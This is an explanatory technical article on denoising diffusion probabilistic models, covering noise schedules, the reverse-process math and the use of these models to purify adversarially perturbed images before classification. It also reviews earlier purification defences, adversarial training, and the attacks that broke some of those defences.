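# Denoising diffusion probabilistic models and their use to purify adversarial inputs

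## Background: generative models, adversarial examples and purification

A denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) is a neural-network method for generating data, most often images. Researchers add random noise to real images a little at a time and train a network to reverse the process. The trained network can then generate a new image from pure noise or remove noise from a real image. Since 2022, researchers have used this second ability to defend image classifiers, which assign labels such as "dog" or "truck" to pictures, against pictures deliberately altered to get a wrong label. This defence is called purification.

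### Generative models and the diffusion idea

A generative model is a probability distribution over data, with parameters fitted to examples. If the fit is good, a random draw from it looks like a new member of the training set. The model can also help restore a damaged image by serving as a prior, meaning general knowledge of what images look like. The damaged image rules out most candidate originals, and the prior gives the relative probabilities of the rest.

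It is hard to build a distribution that is rich enough for photographs and still usable. Any non-negative function of an image becomes a distribution after division by its total over all possible images, but nobody can compute that total for thousands of pixel values. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem with an idea from statistical physics. It defines a forward process, a fixed chain of steps that gradually turns any image into noise, and trains a reverse process that turns noise back into an image. Each forward step must add only a little Gaussian noise, so that its reversal is also very nearly Gaussian. Learning the reverse process then reduces to a long series of regression problems, in which the network estimates only a mean and a variance for each step.

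A Gaussian distribution is the bell curve, fixed entirely by its mean and its variance. Gaussian noise on an image means one independent draw for every colour value, so the noise has no structure of its own. Gaussians are also easy to compare. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

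which is the average, over draws from q, of how much more probable the draw is under q than under p, on a log scale. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping q and p generally changes its value. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every coordinate, it reduces to the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². This is why so much of diffusion training ends up as plain squared error.

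Fitting the model means raising the probability that it gives to the training images. That probability is a sum over every noisy path by which the reverse process could have reached the image, and the sum is out of reach. The variational bound puts a computable ceiling on the negative log-probability instead:

$$-\log p(x_0)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log\frac{p(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T)}{q(x_1,\dots,x_T\mid x_0)}\right].$$

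Here x_0 is the clean image, x_1 to x_T are its increasingly noisy versions, q is the forward process and p is the model. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, and training minimizes it. To estimate the bound, we draw noisy paths from q and average the difference between each path's log-probabilities under q and p. In a diffusion model, the bound is mostly a sum of KL divergences between Gaussians, one for each step, and it is exact if the reverse process perfectly retraces the forward process.

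Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues already used their model as a prior. They added noise as strong as the image signal to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and sampled plausible clean versions from the model. They also cut a 100-by-100-pixel hole in a picture of tree bark and used the model to fill it, so that a crack at the hole's edge continued into the filled region.

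Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) knew of no earlier demonstration that diffusion models could generate high-quality samples, and they provided one in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. On CIFAR-10, their model reached a Fréchet inception distance of 3.17. This score compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. The best competing model in their comparison that also worked without class labels, a version of StyleGAN2, scored 3.26. They kept the 2015 framework and mainly changed what the network predicts and how its errors are weighted in training.

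### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that looks ordinary but that a classifier mislabels because someone has altered it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define x′ as an adversarial example of an original input x if the distance between them is small and the classifier's label for x′ is not the true label.

Most papers measure the size of an adversarial change by its ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With pixels scaled to [0,1], a common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. A common ℓ2 limit on the same scale is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly can move each by only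 about 2.3 levels, but can instead concentrate the change on a few pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every value by the full 8 levels produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. Diffusion models usually work with pixels in [-1,1], where the equivalent limits are twice as large, 16/255 and 1.0.

Finding such a change is an optimisation problem. The gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction to move each pixel value to increase the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in that direction and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted distance.

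How well this works depends on what the attacker knows. An evaluation's threat model specifies this knowledge and the limit on the size of the perturbation. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the classifier's parameters and can at most query it or attack a substitute. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture and weights of the classifier and of any defence, but under Athalye and colleagues' definition does not know the particular random numbers that a randomised defence draws at test time. The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, specifically to exploit that defence.

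Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a given attack. It is an upper bound on the defence's true robustness, since a better attack may lower it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although their original papers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have been enough to break all thirteen.

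### Adversarial training, the main alternative

The standard defence changes the classifier itself. In adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in the form of robust optimisation, the weights θ solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

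where y is the true label, δ the perturbation, ε its size limit and ℓ the loss. In practice, PGD finds a bad δ for each training image and the classifier then trains on the result. Athalye and colleagues could not break this defence beyond what its authors had conceded. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, about 8/255, with pixels in [0,1].

Adversarial training has improved a great deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained models listed on the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. In the CIFAR-10 category with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the strongest model classifies 93.6% of images correctly when they are clean and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. The 98 models in that category average 87.49% and 53.44%. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on clean images, so even the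 strongest adversarially trained model is almost six points less accurate on them.

A more basic weakness is that the defender has to choose an attack to train on. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one type of perturbation must trade off against robustness to another. Models they trained on several types at once did worse than models trained on each type separately. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits usually considered easy, training against three norms together gave a robust accuracy of 50%.

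A model's robustness depends on the size of the perturbation as well as its type. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that a model trained at one perturbation size generalises poorly to others, and that training against large perturbations reduces accuracy on clean and lightly perturbed images. Defences do worse still against a wider set of attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) evaluated 16 defended models on nine attack types, including colour changes and spatial distortions, and found that every model did worse than random guessing against the worst case.

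### Purifiers before diffusion

Purification defends a classifier without changing it. The defender passes each input through a generative model trained only on clean images, which is meant to remove the perturbation and preserve the rest of the image, and then classifies the output. Because training the model does not require choosing an attack in advance, the defence should not be specific to one attack.

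In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN, a model that predicts each colour value from the ones before it and so yields an explicit probability for a whole image. Adversarial images were typically several orders of magnitude less probable under this model than clean ones. Images with harmless random noise were too, so low probability alone does not make an image adversarial. PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a small ℓ∞ distance of the input. An exact search is infeasible, so it goes through the image greedily, one colour value at a time.

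Song and colleagues reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack they tried rose from 32% to 70%. They claimed 46% for PixelDefend in front of an ordinary classifier, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 with pixels in [0,1], but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9%. It had been difficult for attackers to get a usable gradient through the long purification procedure. Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the purifier normally in the forward direction but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. The approximation is close enough to guide an attack because a good purifier changes the image very little.

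*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) defends a classifier with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short random vector z into an image. The defence uses gradient descent to search for the z that makes G(z) closest to the input, then classifies G(z) instead of the input. Samangouei and colleagues tested it on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found images that the generator could produce and that the classifier mislabelled. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, so in principle the defence offers no protection. Accuracy under their practical attack was still 55%, but only because the search is imperfect and fails to reproduce such images exactly.

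Energy-based models did better. Such a model assigns each image an energy U(x), with low energy for probable images, and never needs the intractable total. To purify, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, applied Langevin sampling, which repeats the update

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k)+\tau z_k,$$

where τ is a step size and z_k is fresh Gaussian noise. Each update moves the image slightly downhill in energy and jostles it. Over a long run the chain forgets the perturbation, while it tends to stay near images of the same class for long enough to classify them.

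The defence needs long runs. Hill and colleagues found almost no robustness with 100 steps or fewer, and settled on 1,500. They also had to change how they trained the model, because energy-based models commonly drift into oversaturated images on long runs. With 1,500 steps and the modified training, they measured 84.12% clean and 54.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, with pixels in [0,1]. The attack combined BPDA with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random runs so that the defence's randomness does not mislead the attacker. This result beat the original adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but not the best versions of 2020.

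Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, came closest to the diffusion approach. They trained a network to estimate the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy data, which points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. Such a network is in effect a denoiser, and moving images along the estimated score purified them in far fewer steps than Langevin sampling needs. They also added Gaussian noise before starting, which brings the input closer to the noisy images used in training. For pixels in [0,1], the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the largest change that an attacker limited to 8/255 can make to any one value.

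Without noise, the purifier's accuracy was 76.87% under BPDA but only 47.6% under a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries. A black-box attacker has strictly less information, so its attack should be weaker. Athalye and colleagues list a stronger black-box attack as one of the warning signs that a defence merely hides its gradients. With noise, the black-box attack was weaker, with accuracy of 80.80% compared with 69.71% under the strongest BPDA attack with EOT. Adding noise also lowered clean accuracy from 90.60% to 86.14%; the undefended classifier scored 95.80%.

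The 69.71% was higher than the 64.08% of the best adversarially trained model in the comparison, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because attacks on adversarially trained models use exact gradients, whereas Yoon and colleagues approximated the purifier's. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, point out that naively computing exact gradients through a long purification run takes too much memory, so earlier purification papers had used approximate gradients or black-box attacks. They judged that purifiers as a group still trailed adversarial training, and blamed the generative models, citing GANs that cover only part of the variety in the data, energy-based models with poor samples, and too little randomness.

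### What a diffusion model offers

A DDPM avoids several of these problems. Its samples are good and varied, and noise is part of its design. The forward process has a closed-form formula that can bring an image to any chosen noise level in one step, so a defender can add just enough noise to swamp a perturbation of known size.

Ho and colleagues also use the same denoising network, with one set of parameters, for all 1,000 steps and give it the step number as an extra input. A defender can therefore stop adding noise at any step and start denoising from there without retraining the network. Yoon and colleagues had also trained on many noise levels, but their purifier used an adaptive step rule instead of reversing a matching forward process.

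Training the purifier requires only clean images, not a particular attack or classifier, so an existing diffusion model can be placed in front of an existing classifier. PixelDefend already had this property, and Nie and colleagues combined it with the other two in DiffPure. There is good evidence that this independence helps, but the results are not all favorable. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that purifiers were more robust than adversarially trained models when the type of perturbation changed, but less robust when only the attack algorithm changed. Purifiers also still depend on their training data. When a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 was placed in front of a classifier for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, both clean and robust accuracy dropped sharply.

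## The forward process: adding noise on a fixed schedule

The forward process is the half of a DDPM that needs no training. It takes a clean image x_0 through the noisy versions x_1 to x_T. Its only settings are the number of steps T and the variance schedule β_1, …, β_T, which gives the variance of the noise at each step. Purification uses the same process, so the schedule also determines how well the noise masks an adversarial perturbation and how much of the picture it destroys.

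### One step

A single step is

$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t,\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Each ε_t is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, with mean zero and variance one in every colour value. β_t lies between 0 and 1 and is usually tiny.

The factor √(1−β_t) shrinks the image slightly before the noise is added. Multiplying a quantity by c multiplies its variance by c², and the variances of independent quantities add. So if a colour value has variance one across the dataset, the shrunken value has variance 1−β_t, the noise adds β_t, and the total is one again. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument at each step to show that every x_t has mean zero and variance one if the data do. Such a process is called variance-preserving.

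Real images have only roughly unit variance. Ho and colleagues scale pixels to [-1,1], and values spread evenly over that range would have a variance of 1/3. Each step closes a fraction β_t of the gap between the current variance and one, so the variance rises towards one without overshooting. The network that later removes the noise therefore receives inputs of similar scale at every step.

### Jumping straight to any step

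There is no need to run the steps one by one. Substituting the formula for x_{t−1} into the formula for x_t gives

$$x_t=\sqrt{(1-\beta_t)(1-\beta_{t-1})}\;x_{t-2}+\sqrt{(1-\beta_t)\beta_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t.$$

The last two terms are independent Gaussians, so their sum is also Gaussian, and its variance is

$$(1-\beta_t)\beta_{t-1}+\beta_t=1-(1-\beta_t)(1-\beta_{t-1}).$$

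Two steps therefore act like one larger step, in which the product (1−β_t)(1−β_{t−1}) takes the place of 1−β_t. This suggests a general formula. Write ᾱ_t for the product of (1−β_s) over all steps s from 1 to t. The claim is that

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

For t = 1 this is just the definition of a step. If it holds for t−1, one more step multiplies the image by √(1−β_t), which turns √ᾱ_{t−1} into √ᾱ_t. The noise variance becomes

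$$(1-\beta_t)(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})+\beta_t=1-(1-\beta_t)\bar\alpha_{t-1}=1-\bar\alpha_t,$$

so the formula holds for t as well, and by induction for every step. ᾱ_t is the share of the original signal's variance that remains at step t.

Training uses noisy images from every part of the chain. Producing x_500 one step at a time would take 500 draws of noise for each image, whereas the closed form takes one. Ho and colleagues can therefore pick a random step for each training image and compute the noisy image at that step directly.

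### Signal-to-noise ratio and the equivalent noise level

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at step t is the variance that comes from the image divided by the variance that comes from the noise. For data of unit variance,

$$\mathrm{SNR}(t)=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

Most work on robustness describes noise differently, as something added to an image at full strength. To translate, divide the closed form by √ᾱ_t:

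$$\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}=x_0+\sigma_t\,\epsilon,\qquad \sigma_t^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}.$$

Apart from an overall scaling, x_t is the original image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_t. Conversely, ᾱ_t = 1/(1+σ_t²). In *Constant Rate Scheduling*, Okada, Doi and colleagues (2024) use this form to apply their schedules to models that add noise without shrinking the image.

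Kong, Wang and Srikant (2026), in *Noise Schedule Design for Diffusion Models*, explain that noisy images from two different schedules have the same distribution, up to scaling, wherever their SNRs match. A network trained with one schedule can therefore work with another, provided that its training covered the noise levels the other schedule uses. The network uses the step number only to identify the noise level σ.

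σ is in the same units as the pixels, so a noise level quoted for pixels in [0,1] has to be doubled before the conversion to a DDPM step. The score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues, for example, added noise of standard deviation 0.25 to pixels in [0,1]. That is 0.5 on the [-1,1] scale, which gives ᾱ = 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this corresponds to about step 145. The same calculation can match a step to the noise level that a robustness certificate assumes.

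### The linear schedule

Ho and colleagues set T = 1000 so that generating an image would take as many network evaluations as in earlier work. They increased the noise variance β_t linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over these steps. They could have learned the variances but fixed them in advance, so the forward process has no trainable parameters.

The β values must keep each step small relative to data in [-1,1], so that its reversal is close to Gaussian. Together, the steps must also destroy the image, because generation starts from pure noise and x_T should be indistinguishable from it. Turner and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of steps, larger steps bring x_T closer to pure noise but make each reversal harder. Increasing the number of steps, T, eases this trade-off. With 1,000 steps, Ho and colleagues measured a KL divergence between x_T and pure noise of only about 0.00001 bits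 per colour value.

The shrinking factor accounts for much of the noise's dominance over the image by the last step. The 1,000 variances add up to 10.05, so without shrinking, x_1000 would be the full-strength image plus noise of standard deviation 3.2. With shrinking, rescaling x_1000 to bring the image back to full strength gives noise of standard deviation 157.

### The cosine schedule

Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found that the linear schedule worked well for high-resolution images but was too noisy towards the end for images of 64×64 or 32×32 pixels. They trained a model with the linear schedule on 64×64 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then generated images without the first part of the reverse process. Skipping up to 20% of the steps did not make the Fréchet inception distance (FID) much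 worse, which showed that those steps contributed almost nothing.

Their replacement specifies ᾱ_t directly and works out the β values from it:

$$\bar\alpha_t=\frac{\cos^2\varphi_t}{\cos^2\varphi_0},\quad \varphi_t=\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t+sT}{T+sT},\quad \beta_t=1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}.$$

ᾱ_t falls almost in a straight line through the middle of the process and changes very little near either end. The offset s = 0.008 keeps the first few β values from being too small, because the network had trouble predicting tiny amounts of noise accurately. Nichol and Dhariwal chose its value so that the noise at the very start has a standard deviation slightly below 1/127.5, the spacing between adjacent pixel levels on the [-1,1] scale. They also capped β_t at 0.999. The formula makes ᾱ_T exactly zero and hence β_T equal to one, and the equation for the reverse step would then divide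 by zero. The squared cosine itself was an arbitrary choice, and they expected other curves of similar shape to work as well.

With T = 1000 and σ on the [-1,1] scale, the two schedules compare as follows:

| Step t | ᾱ_t, linear | σ_t, linear | ᾱ_t, cosine | σ_t, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.897 | 0.34 | 0.972 | 0.17 |
| 250 | 0.524 | 0.95 | 0.847 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.079 | 3.4 | 0.494 | 1.0 |
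| 800 | 0.0015 | 26 | 0.094 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 157 | 0.000000002 | about 20,000 |

By step 800, the linear schedule has removed all but 0.15% of the image's variance, while the cosine schedule still has 9.4% left. Under the linear schedule, pure noise can therefore replace x_800 reasonably well, which explains why the last fifth of the schedule was unnecessary. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) gives the same explanation, that the linear schedule discards information faster than necessary.

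The benefit of switching from a linear to a cosine schedule depended on the dataset. On 64×64 ImageNet, with 4,000 steps and the simplest training loss, FID improved from 31.3 to 27.0. On CIFAR-10, FID got slightly worse, from 2.90 to 3.05, although the model's likelihood bound improved. These results give no strong reason to prefer the cosine schedule for sample quality on 32×32 images, the size researchers most often use to test purifiers.

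### Larger images need more noise

The right schedule also depends on the size of the image. Chen (2023), in *On the Importance of Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Models*, points out that neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are nearly identical, so the same noise level destroys less information. Hoogeboom, Heek and Salimans (2023), in *Simple diffusion*, quantify this. Averaging each 2×2 block of a noisy 128×128 image yields a 64×64 version of the picture and halves the standard deviation of the noise, because the four noise values in each block are independent.

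Chen measured the effect on ImageNet. The standard cosine schedule gave an FID of 2.71 at 64×64 pixels, 7.28 at 128×128 and 21.6 at 256×256. A noisier sigmoid schedule lowered the FID at 256×256 to 4.28 but raised it at 64×64 to 3.12. Multiplying the input image by a constant below one, which lowers the SNR at every step, did better still at 256×256, with an FID of 3.52. A noise level that suits the small images in CIFAR-10 may therefore not suit photographs of ordinary size.

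### Signal left over at the last step

Neither schedule quite reaches pure noise. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu et al., 2023) reports that the factor √ᾱ_T, which multiplies the image at the last step, is 0.0064 for the linear schedule and 0.00005 for the cosine schedule. It is larger, 0.068, for Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model with its own schedule.

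A residue of 7% is enough to cause visible errors. Averaging n independent noise values reduces their standard deviation by a factor of √n, so a channel's average brightness remains detectable even when noise hides the individual pixels. During training, the network learns to rely on that average. Generation starts from pure noise, whose average is close to zero, which is medium brightness on the [-1,1] scale. Lin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion therefore produced images of medium brightness even when prompted for a solid black background.

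They fixed this by rescaling √ᾱ_t so that it ends at exactly zero. The input at the last step is then pure noise, which makes predicting the noise trivial, so they also changed the network's target to a mixture of noise and image. Together with two changes to sampling, this improved FID from 22.96 to 21.66 compared with a model trained on the same data without the changes. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024), which describes an image generator built on a successor to Stable Diffusion, reports that an exact zero is unnecessary in practice. For images of 832×1216 pixels, a final σ of roughly 136 to 317 was enough to stop the leak, whereas Stable Diffusion's original schedule ends at about 14.6.

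Another remedy, offset noise, adds the same random shift to the noise at every pixel in a channel. It works, but Lin and colleagues objected that it does not fit the theory of the diffusion process. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (Kutsuna, 2024) presents a version that fits the theory, in which the forward process ends in Gaussian noise centered on a random mean instead of zero. Its experiments used synthetic data in which brightness ranged evenly from black to white.

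The signal left at the end of the schedule matters little for purification. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values per channel, so the noise averaged over a channel has a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the image's average brightness contributes at most 0.0064 at the end of the linear schedule. A purifier also starts from a noised real image rather than pure noise, so it avoids the mismatch between training and sampling from pure noise.

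### Optimised schedules

Turner and colleagues call the choice of schedule a "dark art". They show that, as the number of steps grows without limit, a standard form of the training bound depends only on the SNR at the two ends of the process, which suggests that the schedule between them should hardly matter. It still matters in practice because training estimates the bound from random samples, and the schedule affects how much those estimates vary. Generation also uses a finite number of steps.

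Recent work tries to choose the schedule by a criterion instead of trial and error. *Improved Noise Schedule for Diffusion Training* (Hang, 2024) trains more often on noise levels near σ = 1, where signal and noise are equally strong, and reports better results than with the cosine schedule. Okada and colleagues choose the schedule so that the distribution of noisy images changes at a constant rate. Training with their schedule instead of the linear one improved FID from 2.90 to 2.73 on 256×256 pictures of horses. Optimising the steps used for generation as well improved it to 2.03, but an existing sampling schedule achieved most of that second gain, scoring 2.09 with the same trained model.

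Kong and colleagues treat the choice of schedule as a control problem and minimise an upper bound on the error of the generated distribution. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, the solutions include linear and sigmoid schedules whose settings depend on the number of steps available. In their experiments, the linear schedule was much better with 10 network evaluations, while the sigmoid schedule was generally better with more. The cosine schedule did well on several datasets but poorly on 512×512 ImageNet.

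In *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules*, Esteves and Makadia (2026) give each image its own schedule. They measure how an image's variation divides between coarse structure and fine detail, then set the lowest and highest useful noise levels accordingly. For one image with little coarse structure, the cosine schedule had destroyed the signal by the halfway point, so at least half of its training steps were too noisy. For another with a lot of fine detail, the first 10% of steps barely changed the picture. On 256×256 ImageNet, their smaller model reached an FID of 1.42 in 256 steps, while the baseline reached 1.68 in 512. At 128×128, a more compute-intensive model matched the baseline's FID of 1.30 in 160 steps instead of 512.

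All these comparisons are based on scores for generated images, so they do not establish which schedule is best for purification. A purifier that stops at step 100 never reaches the noisy end of the linear schedule, where most of the wasted steps are.

### A worked example at step 100

Suppose that an attacker has changed a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 per colour value with pixels in [0,1], and that a defender noises it to step 100 of the linear schedule. On the model's [-1,1] scale, the change is at most 16/255, or 0.063. The first hundred β values run from 0.0001 to about 0.0021, and multiplying the hundred factors 1−β_s gives ᾱ_100 ≈ 0.897. Then

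$$x_{100}\approx0.947\,x_0+0.321\,\epsilon,\qquad \sigma_{100}=\sqrt{\frac{0.103}{0.897}}\approx0.34.$$

The picture keeps almost 95% of its contrast. The noise added to each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.34, or about 43 of the 255 pixel levels, which is more than five times the attack's maximum change of 8 levels. The defender would need about 202 steps on the cosine schedule to get the same effect, so a step number means little unless the schedule is known.

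Noise that swamps the attack in each value does not erase it from the image as a whole. If the attacker moves all 3,072 values by the full amount, the change has an ℓ2 length of 3.48 on the [-1,1] scale. Someone who knew the pattern could add up its traces across the image, and it would stand out by 3.48/0.34, or about ten standard deviations. The KL divergence between the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images captures the same point. For a perturbation δ it is

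$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\bar\alpha_t\,\|\delta\|_2^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}=\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma_t^2},$$

which is about 53 at step 100. It falls steadily as σ_t grows, but the pattern does not sink to a single standard deviation until about step 500, when only 8% of the image's own variance is left. A defender who wants to keep the picture recognisable therefore has to stop much earlier and rely on the reverse process to remove the rest of the attack.

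## The learned reverse process: from noise back to data

The reverse process turns a noisy image x_t into a slightly less noisy one, x_{t−1}, and repeats this until it reaches x_0. Nobody can write down the correct steps in advance, so a neural network has to learn them.

### Why the true reverse step is unknown

Bayes' rule expresses the true reverse step in terms of the forward process:

$$q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\frac{q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})\,q(x_{t-1})}{q(x_t)}.$$

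The factor q(x_t | x_{t−1}) is one forward step and has a simple formula. The difficult factor is q(x_{t−1}), the density of noisy images at step t−1, averaged over all possible originals. Calculating it would require the distribution of clean images, which the model is meant to learn. Nichol and Dhariwal write that the reverse step "depends on the entire data distribution".

By Bayes' rule, the reverse step q(x_{t−1} | x_t) is proportional to the forward factor q(x_t | x_{t−1}) times q(x_{t−1}). As a function of x_{t−1}, the forward factor is a narrow Gaussian with a standard deviation of about √β_t. Over such a short distance, log q(x_{t−1}) is almost linear, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean without changing its variance. The mean shifts by about β_t times the slope of log q(x_{t−1}), which is the score. So when β_t is small, the reverse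 step is nearly Gaussian with a variance close to β_t, and the score is the only unknown. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took from William Feller's 1949 work the general result that a diffusion in very small steps has a reversal of the same form.

A Gaussian approximates the reverse step poorly when the forward step is large. Suppose the data consist of the two numbers −1 and +1, and a single forward step turns them into pure noise. The reverse step would have to return −1 or +1 with equal probability, which no Gaussian does. Mo, Zhou and Dasgupta (2026) explain in *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* that, in general, the true reverse step is a mixture over every possible x_0 and is therefore not usually Gaussian.

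### The exact step for a known clean image

Conditioning on x_0 removes the unknown density. By Bayes' rule, q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x_0) is then proportional to q(x_{t−1} | x_0) times q(x_t | x_{t−1}), and both factors are Gaussian in x_{t−1}. The first has mean √ᾱ_{t−1} x_0 and variance 1−ᾱ_{t−1}. The second is centred on x_t/√(1−β_t) with variance β_t/(1−β_t).

Turner and colleagues multiply the two. The inverse variances add, and the new mean is the average of the two means, weighted by inverse variance. The new variance, called β̃_t, follows from

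$$\frac{1}{\tilde\beta_t}=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}+\frac{1-\beta_t}{\beta_t}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\tilde\beta_t=\beta_t\cdot\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t},$$

and the mean is

$$\tilde\mu_t(x_t,x_0)=\frac{\beta_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;x_0+(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the clean image x_0 and the current noisy image x_t. At step 100 of the linear schedule, it is 0.019 x_0 + 0.981 x_100, so one reverse step moves only about 2% of the way towards the clean image.

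### Noise, clean image and score as one prediction

A model that is generating an image has no x_0 to put into this formula, so it uses an estimate. The network of Ho and colleagues is a noise predictor ε_θ(x_t, t), which estimates the noise ε in the closed form x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε. Solving for x_0 gives the denoised estimate:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

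Here σ_t = √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) is the equivalent noise level. The network's output also gives the score. For a fixed x_0, the log-density of x_t is −‖x_t − √ᾱ_t x_0‖²/(2(1−ᾱ_t)) plus a constant, and its gradient is −ε/√(1−ᾱ_t). The score of the whole noisy distribution is the average of these gradients over all the clean images that x_t could have come from. A network trained with squared error learns exactly such an average of the noise. Writing s_θ for the estimated score, all three quantities are interchangeable:

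$$\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta=-(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,s_\theta=x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat x_0.$$

Substituting x̂_0 for x_0 in μ̃_t gives the mean of the learned reverse step. The terms in x_t combine, leaving

$$\mu_\theta(x_t,t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\right)=\frac{x_t+\beta_t\,s_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}.$$

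The second form matches the argument about small steps: undo the shrinking, and move by β_t times the score.

The conversions are exact, but an error in the predicted noise becomes σ_t times as large in x̂_0. On the linear schedule, σ_t grows from 0.34 at step 100 to 157 at step 1,000, so a single network call estimates x_0 far more reliably at the light noise levels that suit purification than at the start of generation. Ho and colleagues also tried a network that predicts x_0 directly, but found early on that it gave worse samples.

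### Tweedie's formula

Even a perfect network could not recover x_0 exactly, because many clean images could have produced the same x_t. What it can learn is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given x_t. Tweedie's formula, which *GEPC* (2026) traces to Robbins in 1956 and Efron in 2011, obtains this average from the score alone. For an input y = x_0 + σε with density p,

$$\mathbb E[x_0\mid y]=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(y).$$

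The proof takes two lines. The density p(y) is the integral over x_0 of the data density times a Gaussian centred on x_0, and differentiating that Gaussian with respect to y multiplies it by (x_0 − y)/σ². Dividing by p(y) turns the integral into an average, so ∇log p(y) = (E[x_0 | y] − y)/σ², which rearranges to the formula. Rescaling y to the DDPM's x_t gives

$$\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]=\frac{x_t+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla\log q(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

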